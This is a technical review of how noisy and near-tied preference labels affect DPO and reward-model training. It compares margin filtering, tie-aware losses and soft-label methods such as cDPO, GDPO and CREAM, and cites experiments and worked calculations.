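| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 | 84.6 | 64.7 |

Random grades reverse fewer winners than their share of the labels suggests, which helps explain the resistance to random noise. A random grade has a three in seven chance of favouring the right response and a one in seven chance of being a tie, so replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels reverses only about 11%, 21% or 32% of the winners. At every level short of 100%, more labels were right than reversed, so training still pushed towards the better response on balance. The losses were uneven across categories. On RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, the more difficult part of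 its chat section, accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, 64% and 55% as the share of random labels rose to 25%, 50% and 75%.

Differences of a few points may be chance. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category was 88% with every label moved by one grade and 80% with clean labels, and it is hard to see why the altered labels would improve it.

The name "systematic shift" is misleading. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, and a label of +3 stays at +3 or becomes +2, so this noise never reverses a winner. It assigns true ties a winner at random. The test shows that a reward model can tolerate errors in the recorded strength of preferences, but not that it can tolerate a judge that is consistently biased in one direction.

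Whether a judge's bias is harmful depends on what the bias varies with. If a judge scores every response one point too high, the differences between responses stay the same. If it always adds a point to the response it reads first, the difference between the first and second response shifts by the same amount in every pair. A model whose cut-offs can move freely can correct for that shift, but the version in this test had symmetrical cut-offs and could not.

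When a judge scores long responses one point too high, the error affects only pairs whose lengths differ, and its sign depends on which response is longer. The same cut-offs apply to every pair, so adjusting them can't correct it. But a reward model can fit these labels perfectly by adding a length bonus to its scores, and it will then look accurate on new labels from the same judge. The extra point does most of its harm on near ties, because it can reverse a half-point difference but not a three-point one.

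### How much data random errors cost

If errors are random, more data can overcome them, but the number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. With 100 labels that are right 55% of the time, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 10 on average, and chance alone moves that surplus by about 10 either way. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the chance variation grows only with its square root, so the number needed for a given reliability is proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. Compared with clean labels, 1.7 times as many are needed at an error rate of 12%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

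Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO and two related losses. They consider labels that flip at a fixed rate, and labels drawn from a logistic function of the quality gap, which come closer to coin tosses as an uncertainty parameter rises. Their analysis covers a limited number of training steps, as in practice, and does not assume that training runs until the loss reaches its minimum. They model the examples as two clusters of points on a sphere, one for each correct answer. With tight and well-separated clusters, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the error rate nears 50%, and the remaining distance shrinks as the dataset grows. With looser clusters, the data requirement grows at least as fast as

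$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2e)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the points cluster. Halving $\gamma$ therefore takes four times as much data.

Im and Li found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using statements from an Anthropic evaluation set and flipping up to half of the labels. For statements about "willingness to make acausal trades", the centres of the two clusters were 18.3 apart, and test accuracy held up well as noise increased. For statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions", they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy began to fall sooner. A smaller model separated both sets less clearly and was less robust to noise. The results are averages over ten runs, which makes them steadier than most in this field.

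Near ties look doubly harmful here, because their error rates are close to 50% and the examples are hard to separate. But the clusters in the theory are groups of prompts, and the two possible answers are single tokens that stay the same throughout, so applying the result to pairs of long responses is an extrapolation. The theory also assumes independent errors and a fixed dataset. Im and Li expect the result to hold when error rates vary between examples, with the average in place of $e$. A dataset that was half clean pairs and half near ties with 45% errors would then be treated as having a 22.5% error rate. That seems optimistic if the errors are concentrated in the distinctions that the policy still has to learn.

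### How much noise public datasets contain

Pan and colleagues estimated label noise in five public datasets as the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. The estimates were 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. AI models produced all the labels in UltraFeedback and some of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, while people labelled the other three datasets.

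These figures count single responses, each with its own label, so they don't measure the share of pairs with the wrong winner. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so every chosen response appears to have counted as good and every rejected one as bad. But a response that beat a terrible alternative may be worse than one that lost to an excellent one, so a classifier that reads one response at a time will conflict with many labels that are correct for the pair. Im and Li cite earlier estimates of 25 to 30% for the same dataset.

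The low figure for UltraFeedback doesn't show that AI labels are accurate either. If a judge consistently favours longer responses, a classifier can learn that preference, and Cleanlab will then find no conflict. It may flag the correct labels that break the pattern. Pan and colleagues cite the low estimates to justify using HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as nearly clean starting points for their noise experiments, which is reasonable for random errors but not for bias. UltraFeedback also collects its responses from many models, so the quality gaps between them are probably much wider than those between two samples from one late-stage policy.

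## The view that near ties should be discarded

The simplest way to deal with an unreliable label is not to train on it. Developers who take this view drop pairs whose responses seem too close in quality and train on the rest with the ordinary loss.

Training on a near tie takes as much computation as training on a clear pair, but the developer gains little from it. For each pair, DPO computes the probability of both responses and then a gradient, and the amount of computation depends on how long the responses are, not on how much they differ in quality. By the earlier arithmetic on random errors, it takes about 58 labels that are right 55% of the time to replace one that is right 88% of the time. Even a correct label is less useful on a near tie, because choosing a response that is better by 0.2 gains a tenth as much as choosing one that is better by 2. Judge bias also determines more of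 the labels on near ties.

A simulation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of small gaps between response scores. It generated Bradley-Terry labels from two sets of scores that ranked the responses in the same order. One set kept the original scores, and the other spaced them evenly, which makes the smallest gap as wide as possible. Training on labels from the evenly spaced set gave more accurate rankings, especially on the closest pairs, but the advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. So rankings with small gaps take more data to learn. The simulation doesn't show that removing close pairs helps, because it widened their gaps and kept them in the data.

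Filtering also saves less than it seems to when an AI judge provides the labels, because a developer can drop a pair only after sampling the responses and running the judge.

### How margin filtering works

Margin filtering comes between labelling and training:

1. Some signal, usually the judge margin, estimates how far apart the two responses in a pair are.
2. If the estimate is below a threshold, the pair goes.
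3. Many developers also set a minimum score for the chosen response, because a wide margin can separate a bad response from a terrible one.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If four responses score 9, 8, 8 and 6, the pair of 9 and 6 stays. If they score 9, 9, 8 and 8, no pair qualifies and the prompt drops out of training.

In 2024, Llama 3's developers discarded near ties based on how strongly human annotators preferred the chosen response. The annotators rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. For both the reward model and DPO, the developers trained only on pairs with the top two ratings and discarded the rest as too similar. They did six rounds of training, with new annotations each time. If near ties became more common over those rounds, as they had with Llama 2, this rule would have discarded a growing share of the labels.

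The minimum difference in judge scores needed to keep a pair can vary from pair to pair. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that extract text from images, requires a difference of 400 points if the better response scores between 800 and 900, but only 200 if it scores 900 or more. It also discards pairs in which both responses score below 800. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) applies the same two tests to safety training, requiring that the risk scores differ clearly and that the winner be acceptably safe.

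*CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a data-preparation toolkit, instead uses a single cut-off that the chosen response must score above and the rejected response must score below. This is a poor test for near ties. A cut-off of 0.7 would keep a pair scoring 0.71 and 0.69 but discard a pair scoring 0.99 and 0.72.

Dropping pairs whose winner changes when the response order is swapped removes those with a margin smaller than the judge's position bias. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response it reads first, its verdict flips when the two scores would otherwise differ by less than 0.5. A judge with no position bias would pick the same winner both times, however close the pair, so this filter removes fewer near ties as judges become less sensitive to order. *FinTrace* (2026) randomizes the order, which doesn't identify close pairs. To identify those, it lets the judge declare a tie,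 and it discards the ties.

Similar wording is a riskier signal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops pairs that score 0.90 or more on a string comparison, on the grounds that they carry no meaningful preference. The two ferry answers, with 17:40 and 18:40, would score about 0.97, so the filter would remove them even though one would make the visitor miss the boat.

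### The reference model's probability gap

Another signal requires no judge. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, keep a pair only if

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|\ge\delta$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, so each term is the average log-probability per token. The outer bars make the gap positive whichever response the reference model favours. A threshold $\delta$ of 1 requires the tokens of one response to be about 2.7 times as probable, on average, as those of the other. In UltraFeedback, pairs with a larger probability gap had a larger difference in GPT-4's scores.

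On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 7.40 after training on all the pairs and 7.80 after training on the 31% that passed a threshold of 2. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57% of the pairs. Mistral 7B rose from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% of them, but only to 6.97 with 48%. No single threshold was best for all three models.

These gains are weak evidence for the filter. Diwan and colleagues compared the filtered data with the full dataset, not with a random subset of the same size, and DPO can improve just from training on less data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that scores on two benchmarks stopped improving or fell after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Diwan and colleagues also used GPT-4 for both the training labels and the test grades.

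The thresholds may not carry over to late training either, when both responses come from the same policy. *P²-DPO* (2026) measured a log-probability margin on 5,733 self-generated pairs, and 95% fell between −0.17 and 0.21. If these are also averages per token, a threshold of 0.5 would have removed nearly all the pairs. *P²-DPO* instead keeps the central 95% and drops the extremes. *TUR-DPO* (2026) picks a rejected response whose probability under the reference model is close to that of the chosen one. So researchers disagree on whether a large probability gap indicates a good or bad training pair.

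### Open recipes of 2025 and 2026

Recent open recipes usually drop exact ties, but they differ on how much more to discard. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) removes only pairs with equal scores and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. The LLM-jp developers require a 2-point difference for helpfulness but only 1 point for safety, which their judge scores from 1 to 5. *AIR* (2025) recommends a margin of 2 or 3. *TUR-DPO* instead keeps ties and gives them less weight.

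*Olmo 3* describes no minimum margin, although its developers ran into the problem that margin filtering is meant to solve. After they updated their data pipeline with a better judge and newer models to write the responses, the new pairs gave an average of 55.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the previous generation's data. The AI-judged AlpacaEval score rose by 12 points, but six of the other eight scores fell. The developers suspect the responses had all become too good to differ meaningfully. They made the rejected responses worse instead of filtering out the close pairs. Their experience supports the claim that close pairs teach little, but it also shows that discarding them isn't the only option.

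### A test with three kinds of noise

To test a filter properly, an experimenter needs to know which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as true quality. A policy with 770 million parameters then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. One task was summarizing Reddit posts and the other was replying helpfully in a dialogue. Three simulated labellers chose the winners:

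- The random labeller gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever the quality gap.
- The stochastic labeller prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable $\gamma$, and a higher $\gamma$ produces more errors.
- The Gaussian labeller adds an error from a normal distribution to each response's score and picks the response with the higher result.

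The last two labellers make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Gao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 to get 20% wrong labels on the summarization task. At that setting, the stochastic labeller mislabels 44% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 and 10% of pairs with a gap of 2. The random labeller mislabels 20% of pairs at either gap.

The win rate after DPO is how often the trained policy's response scored higher than the initial policy's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

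At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal damage. This is a little surprising, because mistakes on near ties should do less damage than mistakes on clear pairs. Stronger penalties for diverging from the reference model didn't reduce the damage, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

The filter kept only pairs whose confidence value, $\sigma(\text{gap})$, was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 and removed more than half of the pairs, which Gao and colleagues did not replace. At that threshold, filtering consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It had no effect under random noise, because the share of wrong labels was the same among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 made results worse for every kind of noise because too little data remained.

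Real filters can remove even more. Tsai and colleagues had 148,764 pairs with a minimum margin of 1 but only 1,815 with a minimum of 5. Filtering can also remove more of some kinds of pairs than others. For one set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp model's training data contained 5,000 pairs produced with low reasoning effort but only 874 produced with high effort. This is probably because all four answers were more often correct with more reasoning, though length limits may also have removed some pairs.

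The test by Gao and colleagues gives filtering an advantage it would not have in practice. The filter used confidence values from the same reward model that defined true quality, so those values always reflected the real difference in quality between the two responses. A developer with such a model could correct every label and would not need a filter.

An ordinary judge's margin includes its own errors. Suppose that quality gaps and the judge's random errors in estimating them are both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $s$ and $v$. The probability that the label is wrong at a judge margin of $D$ is then

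$$P(\text{wrong}\mid D)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{v}\cdot\frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If $s$ and $v$ are both 1, the label is wrong 24% of the time at a margin of 1, and 2% of the time at a margin of 3. So a judge's own margin is a useful signal if its errors are random.

But if the responses become more alike and $s$ falls to a third, 38% and 17% of the labels at the same margins are wrong. With the same judge, error now makes up more of each wide margin, so a threshold that worked in the first round will let through more wrong labels in later ones.

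### When bias produces the margin

The main objection to margin filtering is that it can select for the judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points to the longer of two responses, and the filter requires a margin of 1. If the shorter response is better by 0.1, the judge scores the longer one 1.4 higher, and the pair passes with the wrong label. If the shorter response is clearly better, by 1.5, the judge scores them equally and the filter drops the pair. A longer response can win and pass the filter while being up to 0.5 points worse, whereas a shorter one must be at least 2.5 points better.

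The table shows this calculation for pairs in which one response is long enough to get the bonus, assuming that quality gaps are normally distributed around zero and that the judge makes no other errors.

| Standard deviation of the quality gaps | Pairs kept | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Longer response wins before | Longer response wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 43% | 27% | 93% | 99% |
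| 0.3 | 95% | 50% | 47% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When the gaps are wide, the filter removes many wrong labels. But it also removes most of the pairs in which the shorter response wins, and the policy learns from those pairs that longer isn't always better. When the gaps are narrow, as proponents of discarding near ties expect late in training, the filter keeps almost every pair, and nearly half of the labels are still wrong.

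A stricter threshold solves only part of the problem. A threshold of 2 is higher than the bonus, so in this example it would remove every wrong label. It would keep 31% of the pairs in the first case and 5% in the second. The longer response would win almost all of these pairs, so the policy could still learn to write longer responses.

Real selection methods can show the same pattern. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that two of the strategies it compared strongly favoured pairs whose chosen response was much longer, and argues that selection passes this length bias on to the trained model. Other traits may be affected too. In the data of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o, which was also the judge, wrote the winning response in about 30% of pairs at margins of 1 and 2, and in 35 to 38% at margins of 3 to 5. GPT-4o's responses may have been better,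 but a preference for its own style would produce the same increase.

### Independent judges and limits on length

Defenders of filtering can reply that a second judge should measure the margin. The first judge picks the winner, and the pair stays only if the second prefers the same response by a clear margin. The project on instruction hierarchies similarly keeps a pair automatically only if two judges both approve it and give it adequate scores.

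This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.174 between the errors of language-model judges, where independent errors would give zero. Further training of the judges lowered it only to 0.153 at best.

The effect of this correlation depends on how hard the pairs are. If two judges are each wrong 12% of the time, 1.8% of the labels they agree on will be wrong when their errors are independent, and 4.0% when their errors have a correlation of 0.174. If each is wrong 45% of the time, those figures rise to 40% and 42%. A second opinion about the winner therefore removes few wrong labels on near ties, even when the judges are independent. A second judge can help identify the pair as close, but this requires its margin as well as its verdict. If both judges favour longer responses, though, the second will also report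 a wide margin.

The other reply is to control for length before filtering. The LLM-jp developers did this with their cap on the length ratio, and the *Olmo 3* developers limit the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn data. Without that limit, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the Olmo pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The limit must keep the length bonus below the filter's threshold. If the judge's bonus is 1.5 points for 300 extra tokens and is proportional to the difference in length, a limit of 100 tokens caps it at 0.5. The pair with a true gap of 0.1 then has a margin of at most 0.6, and a threshold of 1 removes it.

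A length limit also discards pairs in which the longer response is better because it is more complete. The Olmo developers accepted lower scores on mathematics benchmarks after DPO to get more concise answers, but the length-limited model did better after later reinforcement learning.

A developer could instead estimate the length bonus and subtract it from every margin before choosing the winner and applying the threshold. This would also recover the pair in which the shorter response was better by 1.5. But longer answers are sometimes better because they say more, and subtracting a simple estimate of the bonus would remove some of that real quality too. Neither method helps with a bias the developer doesn't know about, such as a preference for a confident tone.

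## The view that ties and doubt should be written into the labels

A filter can only keep or drop a pair, but a label can also record that the judge found no difference. Supporters of this view regard a tie as a fact about the pair. In the ferry example, the short correct answer and the chattier one are equally useful to the visitor. From a tie label, the policy would learn that chattiness makes no difference there. Naming a winner would record a preference that doesn't exist, and if the pair were dropped, the policy would learn nothing from it about chattiness. Chen and colleagues also call filtering wasteful, because developers pay for the judgments they throw away.

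A label can record a tie as a third outcome or give the probability that one response is better. A probability also covers pairs where the judge leans one way without being sure.

### A tie outcome for the Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, one can picture a judge who perceives the quality gap $d$ plus a random error from a logistic distribution, and who picks the first response whenever the total is above zero. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, so a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than $\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. This gives

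$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and the tie takes the remaining probability. With a gap of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the better response wins 43% of the time and loses 33% of the time, and the judge declares a tie in the other 24% of cases. Without the threshold, it would win 55% and lose 45%. With a gap of 2, ties fall to 11%.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. It keeps the odds of a win against a loss at $e^d$, as in Bradley-Terry, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. If a win has weight $e^{d/2}$ and a loss has weight $e^{-d/2}$, their geometric mean is 1, so a tie has the same weight at every gap:

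$$P(\text{win}):P(\text{tie}):P(\text{loss})=e^{d/2}:2\nu:e^{-d/2}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. When $\nu$ is 0.32, equal responses tie about as often as in the Rao-Kupper example, and a gap of 0.2 gives 42% wins, 24% ties and 34% losses.

Under Davidson's model, the better response still wins 55% of the decided cases when the gap is 0.2, and under Rao and Kupper's it wins 56%. Under either model, letting the judge declare ties does little to improve the accuracy of its other verdicts on close pairs.

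### Turning the tie models into DPO losses

Chen and colleagues put the policy margin $m$ in place of the gap $d$ and train the policy to make the recorded outcome probable. They call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The DPO-RK loss on a pair is

$$\ell_{\text{win}}=-\log\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad \ell_{\text{tie}}=-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-m-\alpha)+\text{constant}$$

They assume equal responses tie half the time, which sets $\alpha$ to about 1.1 for DPO-RK and $\nu$ to 1 for DPO-D.

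A pair with a winner still raises the margin, as in ordinary DPO. A tied pair pulls the margin towards zero. The pull is zero when the margin is zero, so tied pairs change nothing at the start of training and act only once other pairs have moved their margins. At a margin of 2, the pull has a weight of 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D. Ordinary DPO would push the same pair towards whichever response the judge happened to pick, with a weight of 0.5 from the first step.

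A margin of zero means that the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses, so they need not be equally likely. If the reference model is ten times as likely to give the chattier ferry answer, a tie label preserves that ratio. Tie labels can therefore stop a new bias from growing, but they don't remove one the policy already has.

### Experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese or French sentence from the model BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. For each sentence, they used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, so ties made up half of the combined data. For summarization with Pythia-2.8B, about 15% of the pairs were ties.

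Adding the tied pairs to the training data lowered ordinary DPO's quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on both tied and clear pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on the clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The table shows how four Chinese-English models, all with a $\beta$ of 0.1, treated new pairs. The last two columns give the shares of clear pairs and of tied pairs that each model's margins classified correctly, using Davidson's rule for DPO-D and Rao and Kupper's for the others.

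| Training | Mean margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins, tied pairs | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

The first row shows a problem with filtering. The policy that never trained on ties still strongly favoured one translation in most of them, with margins that averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13. This did no visible harm to translation quality, since the policy's best scores were as good as those of the tie-aware versions. Training with tie labels kept the policy closer to the reference model. The main comparison includes DPO-RK and DPO-D trained only on the combined data, so it can't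 separate the effect of the tied pairs from the effect of the new losses.

The drop in performance under ordinary DPO is also weaker evidence about bad labels than it looks. In each tied translation pair, the translation with the higher BLEURT score was labeled the winner, and BLEURT was also the final test, so every label was correct by that standard. The tied pairs probably hurt because they gave the model little to learn from and kept the margins small.

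### Ties that come from an AI judge

The threshold for declaring a tie in Rao and Kupper's model is a property of the judge, so a judge with sharper perception would declare fewer ties on the same responses. This weakens the claim that a tie is a fact about the pair.

Equal scores are an especially poor sign of equal quality. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both responses in 67% of pairs. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, the scorer that served as ground truth rated one response higher, a difference that tie labels would have erased. When the judge compared the responses in those pairs directly, it picked a winner 98% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

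Judges can overuse ties in direct comparisons as well. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare texts by their relevance to a search query. On one test set, Google's Gemma declared a tie in 44% of cases, and these ties counted as errors. When it picked a winner, it was right 89% of the time. These rates may not carry over to judging responses, which is a different task.

Judge bias produces false ties too. The earlier judge with a 1.5-point bonus for length would report a tie when the shorter response is better by 1.5, and the label would hold back a margin that ought to grow. A filter would at least leave that pair alone. If the two responses are truly equal, the same judge reports a clear win for the longer one, and no tie label appears where it should. (*PLC-DPO* also has a tie state, but as part of a corrected loss.)

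### Training on a probability

For a soft label that gives $y_1$ a probability $p$ of being better, the usual loss is conservative DPO, or cDPO. It mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

$$\ell=-\,p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the policy margin in favour of $y_1$. The gradient has weight $p-\sigma(m)$, so training raises the margin when $\sigma(m)$ is below $p$ and lowers it when $\sigma(m)$ is above $p$. The margin settles at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as it would with many hard labels if a share $p$ of them favoured $y_1$. Soft labels have an advantage when a pair has only one label, because a single hard label sets no limit on the margin.

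*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, GDPO, which multiplies the margin by $2p-1$:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

At a margin of zero, cDPO and GDPO give a pair the same weight, $p-0.5$. The weights diverge as the margin grows. If $p$ is 0.55 and the margin has reached 2, cDPO reduces the margin with a weight of 0.33, while GDPO still increases it with a weight of 0.045. At a $p$ of 0.5, GDPO gives the pair no weight. GDPO therefore filters out close pairs gradually, without a sharp threshold, while cDPO uses them to restrain the policy.

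In tests with labels from Google's PaLM 2-L, GDPO beat both hard labels and cDPO, most clearly when most labels were moderately confident. However, the experimenters built data with many labels between 0.7 and 0.9, which imply a quality gap of 0.8 to 2.2, too large for a near tie. They explain cDPO's weakness by arguing that a model can predict preferences accurately without producing the best response. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, cDPO learned the preferences well, but its most probable action stayed in a low-reward region where the training data had a peak. A smaller $\beta$ would also have moved the policy away from that peak, so the simulation doesn't show that the soft labels caused the problem.

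Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give a rough estimate of how much soft labels add. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal representations to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and turned the difference in scores into a probability. After ordinary DPO on a public dataset, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers in 25.7% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks and two automatic graders. The rate was 22.8% after DPO on new pairs ranked by the classifiers, and 21.4% after cDPO with the classifiers' probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the new pairs. The soft labels account for at most 1.4 points, and the hard labels did better on one of the three benchmarks.

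### Where the probability comes from

The easiest way to record doubt in a label is to use the probability that the judge assigns to each answer token. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early project that trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness. The judge was given two responses and a written principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The developers attributed this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that, for example, labels of 60% are right about 60% of the time.

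The developers then let the judge reason step by step before answering, and its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. The written reasoning usually stated which option was better, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping them to 40–60% helped more, so the developers kept the narrower range.

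Clamping reduces overconfidence but does not identify the doubtful pairs. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 40% or 60%, and a near tie gets the same label as an obvious win. The reward model is then trained toward a score difference of about 0.4 on every pair, instead of the 4.6 that a 99% label would give. Shrinking all differences equally has the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so the benefit may have come from gentler reinforcement learning. To get real soft labels from a judge that reasons first, the developers would have had to sample several chains of reasoning for each pair.

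Developers have other ways to get a probability from such a judge:

- They can ask for one in words. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, probabilities that the judge stated when asked had an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities.
- They can average the probabilities from both orders of the responses. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, found that this gave a better measure of doubt than standard confidence measures did. They used it to decide when a judge should abstain. With a target error rate of 10%, it let them accept up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods.
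- They can repeat the question and count the answers. Five verdicts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 22 percentage points on a close pair, and it takes about 100 to bring that down to 5.
- They can ask several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends keeping the weaker ones too, because their disagreement can mark uncertain cases and a stable bias can be corrected. This requires a set of pairs with known answers, which are hard to get for near ties.

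Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can't measure its doubt if it always gives the same answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. One model, Kev 4B, gave the same verdict every time it was asked each of 439 general questions, but it agreed with the dataset's preferred response only 65% of the time. Labels calculated by counting its verdicts would all have been 0% or 100%.

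### Calibrated labels can still be biased

The probabilities in this test did reflect doubt. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as a claim that most people prefer one response. In most of their tests, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. An emotional tone, or an invented citation on the better response, reversed even confident verdicts.

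Better calibration did not come with less bias, and an invented example shows why it need not. Suppose a judge gives many labels with 70% confidence, half favouring the longer response and half the shorter. If the labels favouring the longer response are right 60% of the time and those favouring the shorter are right 80% of the time, then 70% are right overall and the calibration is perfect. But training targets a margin of 0.85 on all these pairs, when the target should be 0.41 for labels favouring the longer response and 1.39 for those favouring the shorter.

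Soft labels can carry biases into training that hard labels would leave out. For some cues, the typical model in this test kept its verdict on about a fifth of the prompts while its probability moved by more than 10 percentage points. That shift would change a soft label but not a hard one.

Calibration also becomes less accurate as the responses converge. In the earlier calculation with random judge errors, a judge margin of 1 meant a 76% chance of a correct label in early rounds, but only 62% once the spread of quality gaps had fallen to a third of its initial value. A developer who kept using the first round's probabilities would be overconfident in later rounds, where this approach is supposed to help. The developer can correct this by recalibrating in each round on newly checked pairs.

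### CREAM

*CREAM*, by Wang and colleagues, estimates the doubt without any checked pairs or outside judge. It is a version of the self-rewarding loop for models of about 7 billion parameters, which are poor judges when asked for a score. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy samples five responses to each prompt.
2. It ranks them by how much more probable it makes each response than the initial model does. This is the quantity that DPO treats as the reward.
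3. The model from the previous round ranks the same responses in the same way.
4. The procedure compares the two rankings. Five responses form ten pairs, and if the models order eight of them the same way, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. The average over all prompts is the consistency rate $C$.
5. The top and bottom responses in the current ranking form the preference pair. The loss is $C$ times the DPO loss plus $1-C$ times the DPO loss with the two responses swapped.

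This is the cDPO loss with $p=C$. The idea is that two models from successive rounds will agree about a clear pair but often disagree about a near tie, whose order depends on random changes in training.

The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. The models began at 80.24% (Llama-3) and 49.35% (Llama-2).

| Labels | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
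|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own, hard | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| The policy's own, with a fixed mix | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| The policy's own, with *CREAM* | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| From an outside reward model and answer keys, hard | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

*CREAM* clearly prevented damage to Llama-3. After five rounds, the model had fallen to 68.59% with hard labels but was at 82.73% with *CREAM*, slightly below its peak of 83.65%. However, recording doubt in a label does not add knowledge that the labeler lacks. Llama-2 gained about 1 point from *CREAM* and 10 points from accurate labels.

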